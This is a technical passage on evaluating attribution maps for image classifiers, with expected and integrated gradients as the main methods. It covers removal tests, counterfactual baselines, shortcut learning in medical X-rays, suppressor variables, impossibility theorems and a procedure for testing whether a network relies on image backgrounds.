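Removal tests have to replace the removed pixels with something, and choosing the replacement, like choosing a baseline, means deciding what a missing pixel looks like. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, used the deletion game to score more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with more than 2,000 ImageNet images. They tried noise, constant colours, shuffled pixels and several other replacements. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement, so someone who wanted a particular method to win could look for a replacement that favoured it.

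They also prove that this happens in linear models. If the deletion test replaces the removed pixels with zeros, IG and three other methods, including the product of gradient and input, get the best possible score. If the test adds uniform noise to the pixels instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best.

The reason is easy to see. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing pixel $i$ by the value $r_i$ lowers the score by

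$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i),$$

which is exactly the IG attribution with $r$ as the baseline. The best order for removing pixels is therefore the order that IG gives when its baseline equals the replacement. If the replacement is a random training image, the average drop is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the training set's mean at that pixel, and EG gives the best order.

The earlier classifier, $f = 4(1 - o) + b$, detects a dark bird. In the photograph of a black bird on a white sky, painting the bird black does not change the score, while painting the sky black lowers it by 1. In a deletion test with black replacements, the map that highlights the sky would therefore rank higher. With mid-grey replacements, removing the bird lowers the score by 2 and removing the sky lowers it by 0.5, so the map that highlights the bird would rank higher.

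This probably explains why the blurred baseline did so well when the replacement pixels were blurred. It may also have helped the training-image and uniform-noise baselines, which both average to near mid-grey, like the mean colour of many photographs. Sturmfels and colleagues suspected this too. They wondered whether uniform noise would do better still if the replacement pixels were also noise, and training images if the replacement pixels came from another photograph, but they left these tests for later.

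Picard and colleagues got a much steadier ranking from the insertion game, but the insertion score may largely reflect how quickly adding a map's top pixels makes the image resemble the training data. The game starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and about 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the training data. They judged this by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's own features. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

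Sturmfels and colleagues raise the same worry about removal tests in general. If it is a reason to reject the tests, it is also a reason to distrust the gradients that EG computes on blends.

Some researchers retrain the network on the damaged images so that it adapts to them. But if two features are strongly correlated, the retrained network can switch from one to the other. Suppose the original network uses only the bird to recognise a goldfinch, and goldfinches usually appear in front of leaves. With the birds removed, the retrained network could learn to use the leaves and remain accurate. The test would then suggest that the bird had not mattered much.

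Filling the gaps with realistic content doesn't solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A generative model used to fill in the snow would add more snow, leaving the evidence in the image. They propose instead an artificial image, different for each network, that brings all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This removes more information than the usual replacements do when the resulting images are equally unusual.

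### How much attribution falls outside the mask

The most direct measure for the background problem is the outside share, the fraction of total attribution that falls outside a hand-drawn mask of the relevant region. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues use it in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, under the name "false positive attribution rate". They trained one classifier on each of three medical datasets and evaluated the maps on scans for which experts had marked the diseased region:

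- 80 manometry recordings, which are maps of the pressure in the gullet during swallowing
- 263 chest X-rays of patients with air around a lung (pneumothorax)
- 277 brain MRI scans with tumours

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Training images (EG) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

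The standard errors are 0.02 or less. EG and the black baseline are nearly equal on manometry and chest X-rays. They differ clearly only on brain MRI, where EG puts ten percentage points more of its attribution outside the tumour.

The difference term probably explains this. The tumours in these scans mostly appear bright, and the area around the head is black. A black baseline gives this area no credit and the bright tumour a lot, which is ideal for these scans. EG's baselines are scans of other patients, whose heads have different outlines, so pixels around the edge of the head can get credit. If so, a white baseline should do badly on the same scans, and it does, with an outside share of 0.84. The black baseline's good result may therefore have more to do with how MRI scans look than with any general advantage over EG.

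Guided IG, which bends the path to avoid steep gradients, had the same outside shares as ordinary IG with a black baseline on all three datasets, to two decimal places.

Whether an outside share of 0.92 is poor depends heavily on the size of the mask. A map that gives every pixel the same attribution has an outside share of one minus the mask's fraction of the image. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026), which used the same chest X-ray dataset, reports that the masks cover 1.4% of the image on average, so a uniform map would score about 0.986. EG puts 8% of its attribution inside the masks, nearly six times as much as a uniform map would.

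The mean squared errors that Geiger and colleagues report give an estimate of the mask sizes for the other two datasets. Each error compares a map with its mask, which is 1 inside the diseased region and 0 elsewhere. A completely dark map would have an error equal to the fraction of the image that the mask covers. Most attribution maps are dark almost everywhere, so their errors should be close to that fraction. For the chest X-rays, the errors with the five baselines are between 1.3% and 1.6%, which fits the known mask size of 1.4%. The errors are 4.5% to 4.9% for manometry and 2.5% to 2.9% for brain MRI.

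If the masks cover about 5% and 3% of these images, uniform maps would score about 0.95 and 0.97. EG would then put roughly three times as much attribution on the diseased region as a uniform map in manometry, and roughly eight times as much in brain MRI, where the black baseline would put about twelve times as much. By these rough figures, EG does far better than chance on all three datasets, even though most of its attribution falls outside the mask.

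### Baselines that remove only the evidence

Geiger and colleagues think the usual baselines fail because they aren't plausible healthy versions of the scan. A black image isn't an X-ray at all, and a random training image is usually an X-ray of someone whose ribs and heart are in different places. In their view, a good baseline has a score near zero for the disease, looks like a real scan and stays close to the input. A counterfactual baseline, the same patient's scan without the disease, fits this description.

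A perfect counterfactual provably gives no credit to any pixel outside the diseased region, because those pixels are the same in the original image and the counterfactual.

Perfect counterfactuals are rarely available, so the paper also limits the error of an imperfect one. Let $c$ be the perfect counterfactual, $b$ any other baseline, and $A(b)$ the list of gradient terms on the path from $b$. The two maps differ by

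$$\mathrm{IG}(x, b) - \mathrm{IG}(x, c) = (x - c)\circ\big(A(b) - A(c)\big) + (c - b)\circ A(b),$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. At any $\alpha$, the blends on the two paths are $(1-\alpha)\,\|b - c\|_2$ apart. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the gradient terms therefore differ by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|b - c\|_2$. If no slope is larger than $G$, the total error satisfies

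$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x, b) - \mathrm{IG}(x, c)\|_2 \le \Big(\tfrac{L}{2}\,\|x - c\|_2 + G\Big)\,\|b - c\|_2.$$

A baseline closer to the perfect counterfactual has a smaller maximum error. For EG, the average distance of its baselines replaces $\|b - c\|_2$, and unrelated training images are presumably quite far away. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a distant baseline may still give a good map. The bound also doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their gradient jumps at the borders between linear regions and no finite $L$ exists.

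To test the idea, Geiger and colleagues pasted tumour-shaped objects into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them. Each altered scan therefore had a perfect counterfactual, the original scan. As they moved the baseline from the original scan towards a black image, the share of attribution outside the object gradually rose.

Two methods generated the healthy version of a real patient's scan. The first uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs it. This method adjusts the patient's code until the classifier is 99% confident that the reconstruction is healthy, or for at most 50 steps. The second adds noise to the patient's scan, then uses a diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise from scans, to remove it while guiding the result towards the label "healthy". Varying the VAE's code or using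 fresh noise in the diffusion model produced the many baselines for expected gradients.

| Map | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EG, all training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| EG, healthy training images only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| IG, one diffusion counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| EG, 50 diffusion counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| EG, 50 VAE counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
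| Scan minus diffusion counterfactual, no gradients | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Counterfactual baselines have the lowest outside shares on all three datasets, although a plain blurred baseline (0.87) comes close on chest X-rays. Restricting EG's baselines to healthy training images hardly helps, so the diseased scans among them can't be the main problem. Using a baseline that shows the same patient seems to matter more. Averaging over 50 counterfactuals instead of using one makes almost no difference.

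The chest X-rays improved the least in relative terms, and their counterfactuals were also the least convincing. In the classifier's features, the diseased X-rays were 414 away from the healthy ones, and the diffusion counterfactuals were still 348 away from them. Two halves of the healthy set were only 21 apart.

A more basic reason to be careful with these results is that the proof about perfect counterfactuals works for any classifier. If a counterfactual removes a goldfinch and keeps the greenery, the greenery gets no credit, even if the network relies on it. A low outside share would then be a property of the baseline and would not show whether the network relies on the background.

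The generated counterfactuals aren't perfect, and the plain difference between scan and counterfactual lies mostly outside the mask (last row of the table), so the gradients clearly help to find the diseased region. But the advantage over ordinary EG could come entirely from the difference term, without the gradients having become more accurate. On average, the diffusion model changed pixels inside the mask 3.2, 2.1 and 5.4 times as much as pixels outside it (in the order of the table). If ordinary training images differ from the scan about equally in both places, the difference term alone should multiply the ratio of inside to outside attribution by about the same factors. The actual ratio rose by factors of only 1.7, 2.0 and 2.0.

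The diffusion model also doesn't use the classifier. It learns how healthy and diseased scans differ, so its counterfactual shows what a doctor might look for, whether or not the classifier uses it. The VAE method is guided by the classifier, so it could change a background that the classifier relies on. But the classifier's quirks then influence the baseline that is supposed to help explain it. Geiger and colleagues mention this circularity as a reason for also testing the diffusion model.

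### Comparisons on ordinary photographs

Results from X-rays may not carry over to goldfinches, and few comparisons on ordinary photographs include EG and measure overlap with the object. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, do both. They computed the share of *positive* attribution inside object masks for about 900 ImageNet photographs. Subtracting their figures from one gives the outside share:

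| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| EG | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Best of the eight methods | 0.39 | 0.45 |

EG ranks second to last on both networks, ahead of only plain gradients. These results give some support to the claim that EG highlights backgrounds more than other methods do. But IG does only slightly better, and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap on both networks.

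The comparison also doesn't show what would happen with a black baseline, because zero represents the average colour in these experiments. EG used 50 random draws from a pool of 100 training images, while IG used 50 carefully spaced points on a single path. Noise from the draws adds positive attribution across the image, so a few hundred draws might have removed the difference between EG and IG.

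On a combined insertion and deletion score with blurred replacements, EG did slightly better than IG on ResNet-50 (0.085 against 0.080) and slightly worse on ViT-B/16 (0.149 against 0.164). These results don't show the clear advantage over IG that Yang and colleagues found for EG either.

Looking at maps by eye can give a different impression from measuring them. Murphy and Shrestha describe example maps in which EG, SmoothGrad and a blur-based method spread attribution into the background. On ResNet-50, however, SmoothGrad and the blur-based method both had outside shares of about 0.43, below IG's 0.48. This mismatch is another reason not to rely on a few example maps, including those behind the original claim about EG.

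Cedro and Chlebus tested GradientSHAP on 11 networks, using photographs of cats and dogs as well as chest X-rays. If the animal covered $K$ pixels, they took the $K$ pixels with the highest attributions and counted how many lay on the animal. A random ranking would place about 30% of them there, because the animal covers 29.7% of the picture on average. GradientSHAP placed between 33% and 36% there, although nearly all the networks separated cats from dogs almost perfectly.

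Ordinary IG and GradientSHAP never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points on any network or dataset, as one would expect if GradientSHAP ran with a single constant baseline. If it did, these results are better evidence about IG with added noise than about EG with training images.

The same study proposes a measure that takes signs into account. It averages the share of positive attribution inside the mask and the share of negative attribution outside it. GradientSHAP scored almost exactly 0.5 on every network. This sounds like half marks, but it has little to do with how much attribution lies on the animal. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of both the positive and the negative attribution is inside the mask. The measure is then

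$$\frac{s + (1 - s)}{2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

whatever $s$ is. The result does suggest that attributions on the animal are no more likely to be positive than those on the carpet behind it. For someone who hopes that the signs will separate evidence from background noise, this is discouraging.

The resolution of the maps also affects these comparisons. The pointing game, a popular measure, checks whether the highest value in a map lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that some methods give the same value to whole patches, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for the maximum. The usual rule counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. In the paper's tests, picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of two patch-based methods. EG assigns a separate value to each pixel, so for a fair comparison with a coarser method, all maps should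 first be averaged over squares of the same size.

### What a mask takes for granted

All the overlap measures are based on the assumption that the network ought to use only the object. Geiger and colleagues found a sign that this may be wrong for their classifiers. They took the maps from the black baseline and deleted everything outside the mask, so the outside share was zero. If the classifiers relied only on the diseased region, removing pixels in the order ranked by these cleaned maps should have lowered the classifiers' confidence quickly. It didn't do so consistently on any of the datasets.

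Either the classifiers use information from outside the masks, or the replacement pixels disturbed them so much that the order of removal hardly mattered. Geiger and colleagues couldn't tell which, and the results changed with the replacement. They decided not to judge their maps by removal tests, which is understandable because they wanted to know whether the maps make medical sense. But if the classifiers do use the surrounding tissue, some of the attribution that counts as false in the outside share is correct.

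Sturmfels and colleagues built a case in which scoring attribution maps against a mask of the object would definitely favor the wrong method. They changed the brightness of the top left corner of handwritten digit images so that it indicated the digit, and the network learned to rely on the corner. EG highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, traced the digit. The edge detector would have scored higher against a mask of the digit.

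## When the classifier really does use the background

In the altered digit images, attribution maps should highlight the corner. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* sets the brightness of the corner patch to $255 \times y/9$, where $y$ is the digit, so a 0 has a black patch and a 9 has a white one. The network classifies over 99% of these images correctly, and removing the patch from the test images confirms that it relies heavily on the patch. The edge detector's map is therefore wrong, even though it looks better. IG with a black baseline would give no attribution to the black patch on a 0, but EG can.

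Expected gradients can highlight the background because of a flaw in the method or because the classifier really uses the background. To tell which, researchers have to change the background and check whether the classifier's output changes.

### How much classifiers rely on the surroundings

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as bird, dog and vehicle. Each class had 450 test images, so random guessing would get 11% right. They pasted some objects onto the background of another photograph of the same class, and some onto the background of a photograph from a randomly chosen class. They also made a test set of backgrounds alone, repeating a strip of the surroundings over the whole image to cover the object.

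| Test images | Five networks trained on ImageNet | Five networks trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 91–97% | 87–98% |
| Object on a background of the same class | 70–85% | 76–91% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 56–78% | 54–78% |
| Background only | 12–21% | 42–46% |

Replacing a background of the same class with one of a random class lowers the accuracy of the ImageNet networks by 6 to 14 percentage points, and that of the others by 13 to 22. Xiao and colleagues use this drop to measure reliance on the background. They don't compare with the original photographs because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could also cause errors.

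They also report that a network trained on the nine classes needs the background for about 35% of the images, meaning that it classifies the original image correctly but gets it wrong when the object is on a random background. Putting the object on a background from the same class also causes errors, so the editing itself probably accounts for some of the 35%.

Backgrounds mislead the network much more in the worst case than on average. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one of the available backgrounds makes the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background makes it predict "insect" for 52% of the objects that aren't insects.

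More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but also less easily misled by a wrong background. All these networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for current ones.

Training can reduce a classifier's reliance on the background. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds got only 15% of the background-only images right, and its attribution maps for two example photographs highlighted more of the object. Maps should change this way when a network stops using the background, though two photographs are not much evidence.

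These figures make it quite plausible that a goldfinch network uses greenery. But they are averages over thousands of images, so someone interpreting a single map still has to test whether the network used the greenery in that photograph.

### Chest X-rays with the answer in the corner

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used EG to find such a problem in medical classifiers. They trained networks the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, while the roughly 112,000 negative ones came from a single hospital in the United States. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

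The EG maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. These letters differed in style between the two sources.

The maps alone would not have shown that the classifier used the background. A white letter in a dark corner differs strongly from most baselines, so even a small slope could give it a lot of credit. The baselines were also all COVID-negative training images, so features that differ between the sources get a larger difference term. However, DeGrave and colleagues repeated the maps with baselines from another collection of X-rays and got similar results. They also justify their method by saying that it provably gives no importance to unimportant pixels, but this is the dummy property, which excludes very few pixels in a trained network.

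The stronger evidence comes from editing the X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues exchanged the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19:

- The negative X-ray's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million.
- The positive X-ray's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to the reported p-values, only four of these swaps raised the negative X-ray's score more than swapping the letters did, and none lowered the positive X-ray's score more.

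They tested the shoulders in a similar way, because these tended to reach the top edge of the image in positive X-rays and to be slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. EG highlighted the shoulders only after the move, as one would expect if the network relied on their position. Each of these figures describes only one X-ray or one pair, but the effects are very large.

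A third line of evidence, which doesn't depend on attribution, comes from generative networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. These networks often added or removed the letters, and the classifiers usually assigned the altered X-rays to the opposite class. This makes it more likely that the letters matter, although the generative networks also changed many other things.

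A later paper, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, reports similar highlights on heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations in its gradient maps. The paper says only that these highlights *possibly* represent shortcuts, and a map alone can't support a much stronger conclusion.

### Pixels that say nothing about the label

A network can also make good use of background pixels that are unrelated to the label. Suppose a classifier has to tell pale birds from dark ones. Let $z$ be 1 for a pale bird and −1 for a dark one, with both equally common. Let $n$ be the strength of the light relative to its average, which has nothing to do with the kind of bird. The light brightens the bird and the wall behind it equally, so the bird pixel is $o = z + n$ and the wall pixel is $b = n$. The score

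$$f = o - b = z$$

is then correct for every photograph.

The wall pixel is a **suppressor variable**. It is useless on its own for telling the birds apart, but the classifier subtracts it to cancel the noise in the bird pixel. If $n$ is normally distributed with standard deviation 2, a classifier using only the bird pixel would be right 69% of the time, compared with 100% for one using both pixels.

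Both pixels average zero over the training set, so EG gives the bird $o$ and the wall $-b$. Take a pale bird in dim light, with $n = -2$. The bird pixel is −1, the wall pixel is −2 and the score is 1. EG gives the bird −1 and the wall +2. All the positive credit is on the wall, so someone seeing this map might conclude that the network recognises pale birds by their dark walls. In bright light, with $n = 2$, the bird gets 3 and the wall −2.

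Whether this is an error depends on what an attribution is supposed to describe. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* mentions a debate about whether attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data".

If attributions should be true to the model, the wall should receive attribution, because the score depends on the wall pixel as strongly as on the bird pixel. Repainting the wall could change the prediction, and a map that gave the wall zero would not show this.

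If attributions should be true to the data, the credit given to the wall is misleading. The wall's brightness is unrelated to the kind of bird, so a map of the evidence for "pale bird" shouldn't include it. The covariance between each pixel and the score over the training set is one measure that leaves the wall out. In this example, the covariance is 1 for the bird pixel and 0 for the wall pixel.

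But covariance can wrongly credit pixels that the network doesn't use. If goldfinches usually sit among leaves and the network uses only the bird, the leaves still correlate with the score, so covariance would give them credit. EG would give them zero. Being true to the model therefore seems the better aim when the question is whether a classifier uses the background. A doctor who wants to learn where a disease is visible might reasonably prefer a method that is true to the data.

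Equally accurate networks can also use different parts of the image, such as the bird or the leaves. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. The proof needs only the "Rashomon property", which roughly means that the features that matter can differ between equally good models.

Suppressors can also distort the results of the background swaps of Xiao and colleagues. A wall from another photograph brings that photograph's lighting with it, whether the bird there is pale or dark. Either swap reduces the accuracy in the example from 100% to about 64%, so the gap between the two swaps is zero even though the classifier depends heavily on the wall. A classifier given only walls would do no better than chance. Suppressors, rather than rough edges, could therefore explain some of the accuracy that real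 networks lose when the new background comes from an image of the same class.

### Tests with a planted answer

Because there is no correct map to compare against, researchers design the training data so that a network learns to use or ignore a particular part of the image. They check that it does, and then see what the attribution methods highlight.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects onto photographs of scenes. Their dataset, BAM, has 100,000 images, with 1,000 for each combination of ten objects and ten scenes. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The scene network was right 94.0% of the time with the objects present and 95.5% without them, but only 9.8% when the scene was replaced with grey. It therefore doesn't need a pasted dog to classify the scene, just as a classifier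 doesn't need irrelevant greenery to recognize a goldfinch.

Yang and Kim then checked whether the dog got less attribution than the piece of scenery it covered. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a coarser method that uses one of the network's last layers, passed this test most often. They also tested IG, but not EG or GradientSHAP.

In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to an image hardly changed any of the network's logits. Most methods, including IG, still gave the region noticeably more attribution in over 80% of the images. This doesn't necessarily mean the methods were wrong, because the maps showed only positive attributions. If one half of the dog adds 3 to the score and the other half subtracts 3, the dog has no overall effect, but the map still shows the 3 that the first half added. The adjustment only required the total effect to be small, so it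 may well have produced dogs whose parts cancel out in this way.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did include EG in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They put every bird in their training set in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then got 97% right on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

The test compared the maps for 190 images with an ideal map that gives all the credit to the background and none to the animal. It measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. EG scored 0.63, plain gradients 0.62 and IG 0.70. EG therefore detected the shortcut, though IG's maps were slightly closer to the ideal.

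With a second reference map, EG and IG both scored 0.85. This reference weights the ideal map by the attributions for the same background without the animal, so each method is partly compared with itself. Another method, VarGrad, scored 0.98 with this reference and 0.075 with the first, which suggests the two references measure quite different things.

These scores all come from a network that relied on the background, so a method that highlighted backgrounds for every network would also have scored well.

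In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers and rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With IG maps, the median rating was 3 for both a normal classifier and one that relied on the background. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, it was 4 for the normal classifier and 2 for the one that relied on the background. EG was not part of this experiment.

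In a smaller example, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) trains a network to associate airplanes with blue sky. In one image, IG highlights both the airplane and the sky, while a smoothed variant of IG picks out the sky. If the network used both, the IG map could be more accurate, so here too a cleaner map isn't necessarily better.

### Unknown shortcuts and false alarms

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when users, unlike the researchers in the bird and dog test, don't know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). A network counted as relying on the signal if adding it changed the prediction to that class more than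 85% of the time. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%.

The attribution methods, which included IG but not EG or GradientSHAP, could detect a visible tag or stripe when the user knew about it and had images that contained it. They were less effective at detecting the blurred background, which is worrying for anyone interested in backgrounds, because blur has no obvious location or shape to stand out in a map.

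When the user had only images without the signal, the methods could not reliably distinguish the faulty networks from the normal ones. An ordinary map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. EG could in principle highlight the empty corner if many of its baselines had a tag there, as it did with the corner without a seagull. But a user who didn't know about the tag would probably mistake that highlight for noise.

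The methods also highlighted the signal in networks that didn't rely on it. A bright tag has a large difference term with most baselines, so EG would probably have the same problem, and feature leakage could make it worse.

A study with 200 participants gave similar results. Half of them were not told about the possible signals, and none of the explanations helped this group detect a faulty network. The only attribution method in the study was SmoothGrad, which did not help the informed group either.

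Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared 16 methods from the Captum library, including IG and GradientSHAP. They trained networks to respond to small patches placed anywhere in an image. A smiley face, for example, made a ResNet-50 classify an image as "bullfrog" about 96% of the time. For a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, they then computed the correlation between each method's map and the outline of the patch on 100 images.

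Only occlusion, which covers each part of the image in turn and records the change in score, consistently beat a simple edge detector. Five other methods beat the edge detector on average, mostly by a modest amount. IG and GradientSHAP did not.

This is a poor result for a shortcut the networks had learned so well, but the measure is strict. A network may need only the eyes of the smiley face, and a map that highlights just the eyes correlates weakly with the whole patch. A mix of positive and negative attributions inside the patch also lowers the correlation, even when all of them are correct. Casper and colleagues also used Captum's methods off the shelf. If that included GradientSHAP's default of five samples, its maps were very noisy.

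Occlusion probably did well because it changes a whole region and measures the effect on the score directly. It has difficulty with very small or very large features and with combinations of features, so it might also miss a blurred background.

### Why a map alone can't settle the question

Improving the methods might not be enough to fix the poor results in these tests, because *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more basic limit on what users can infer from attributions. Suppose a user uses a pixel's attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the score responds to that pixel near the photograph, such as "it stays the same" and "it rises". Without further knowledge about the network, no decision rule can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

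The theorem has three conditions.

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the score is a sum of functions of single pixels, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function. The paper's definition of IG averages over a distribution of baselines, so it includes EG.
- The pixel can take other values around its value in the photograph, and some of the baselines lie outside the range of changes that the user asks about.
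- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the photograph with different, piecewise linear behaviour further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Guessing has an exact meaning here. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that there is none, both for the least favourable model. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on each, and always answering "it rises" achieves 1 and 0. The theorem states that

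$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so the two can never add up to more than 1.

Suppose a green pixel's brightness $b$ is 0.5 in the photograph, 0 in half of the baselines, and 1 in the other half. If the score $f$ depends only on $b$, expected gradients gives the pixel an attribution of $f(0.5) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(0) + f(1)\big)$.

| Score | Effect of a small change at $b = 0.5$ | EG |
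|---|---|---|
| $0$ | None | 0 |
| $b - 0.5$ | Slope of 1 | 0 |
| $-2.5 \times \max(b - 0.6,\ 0)$ | None | 0.5 |

A pixel can get an attribution of zero whether the model ignores it or responds to it. The third model doesn't react to small changes in the pixel at all, but the pixel gets a positive attribution because the model penalises very bright values, which some of the baselines have. The proof generalises this by fixing the model's behaviour near the photograph, then adjusting the slope further away until the attribution reaches any chosen value.

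The paper extends the theorem to groups of pixels, which could make up a whole background. The functions in the proof are sums of simple one-pixel functions, so a network could represent them with a few ReLU units per pixel. The stated condition sounds much more demanding because, for a background of 40,000 pixels, it allows for functions with $2^{40{,}000}$ linear pieces.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, which training might never produce, so it doesn't show that EG is wrong about most trained networks. It also doesn't cover changes that span the full range of the baselines. In the one-pixel example, EG correctly gives the average effect of replacing the pixel with its value in a baseline, but it can't give the effect of a smaller change.

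Bilodeau and colleagues tested several methods on trained networks, using three image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted which changes affected the output most. IG, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model near the image) all did about as well as guessing on all three collections. They did not test EG. Predicting the effect of single pixels is also unusually hard, and people rarely need to know whether one particular pixel matters.

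The alternative they suggest is to query the network directly. For a single feature, if the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the feature, $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with a sensitivity of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and they never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten pixels, the paper puts the number at roughly 20,000 trials, because the cost grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Nobody could search all possible backgrounds this way, so it makes more sense to choose a few informative ones.

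### How to test a highlighted background

The basic test changes the background and the object separately. It takes four scores for each replacement image:

1. Outline the object in the photograph, and record the score of the whole photograph ($A$).
2. Keep the object and replace everything outside the outline with the replacement image ($B$).
3. Keep the background and replace everything inside the outline ($C$).
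4. Record the score of the replacement image by itself ($D$).

Then $A - B$ is the effect of the background when the object is present, and $C - D$ is its effect when the object is absent. Logits are best for this, because a probability close to 1 may hardly change even when the background contributes a lot.

For a direct comparison with an EG map, the replacement images should be the baselines that EG used. Completeness then requires the map's object and background sums to add up to the average of $A - D$. If the score is a function of the object plus a function of the background, the background sum equals both the average of $A - B$ and the average of $C - D$. If the score is the product of one object pixel and one background pixel, the background sum is exactly halfway between those two averages. A real network follows neither rule exactly, but a background sum far outside the range between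 the two averages is suspicious.

Suppose the goldfinch photograph has a logit of 12 and the baselines average 1. EG gives the bird 7 and the greenery 4, with enough draws to rule out sampling noise. The four scores could then reveal very different situations:

| Effect of the greenery with the bird, $A - B$ | Effect without the bird, $C - D$ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | The network uses the greenery, about as much as the map suggests |
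| 0 | 8 | The greenery is spare evidence that matters only if the bird is missing |
| 8 | 0 | The greenery matters only together with the bird |
| 0 | 0 | The credit comes from the blended images |

All four cases can produce the same regional sums. $A - B$ is more useful for telling whether this goldfinch would still be recognised in front of a wall. The results for individual baselines also help, since positive and negative effects can cancel in the average.

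The main weakness of the test is that the edited images look strange. A goldfinch surrounded by pieces of a fireboat is no more natural than a blend of the two, so some of the change in score may be a reaction to the editing. There are several ways to check this:

- Paste the object onto the background of another photograph of the same class, as Xiao and colleagues did. If this lowers the score as much as a background from a different class, either the editing or a suppressor is probably responsible.
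- Paste the object back onto its own background after the same cutting and smoothing. Any drop in the score must then come from the editing, because nothing else has changed.
- Swap random patches of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did. This works best for small details such as letters or watermarks.
- Use several plain backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, places cut-out objects on black, white and noise with a natural mix of coarse and fine detail. An effect that appears with only one of these may be due to the contrast between that background and the object.

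Removing the object may not remove all the evidence of it. Xiao and colleagues avoided software that fills the gap with realistic content, because it can restore that evidence, as with the snow around the huskies. Even when they filled the gap with repeated strips, its shape could still provide clues about the object. A network trained only on cut-out objects classified about 23% of their background-only images correctly, twice the rate of guessing, apparently because it could infer the size of the missing object.

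The last step is to compute EG again with baselines that all keep the photograph's own background and change only the object. The background then automatically gets zero attribution, and the object gets all of $A - C$. The map shows which parts of the bird matter in front of this greenery. As with counterfactual baselines, the zero for the greenery doesn't mean that the network ignores it.

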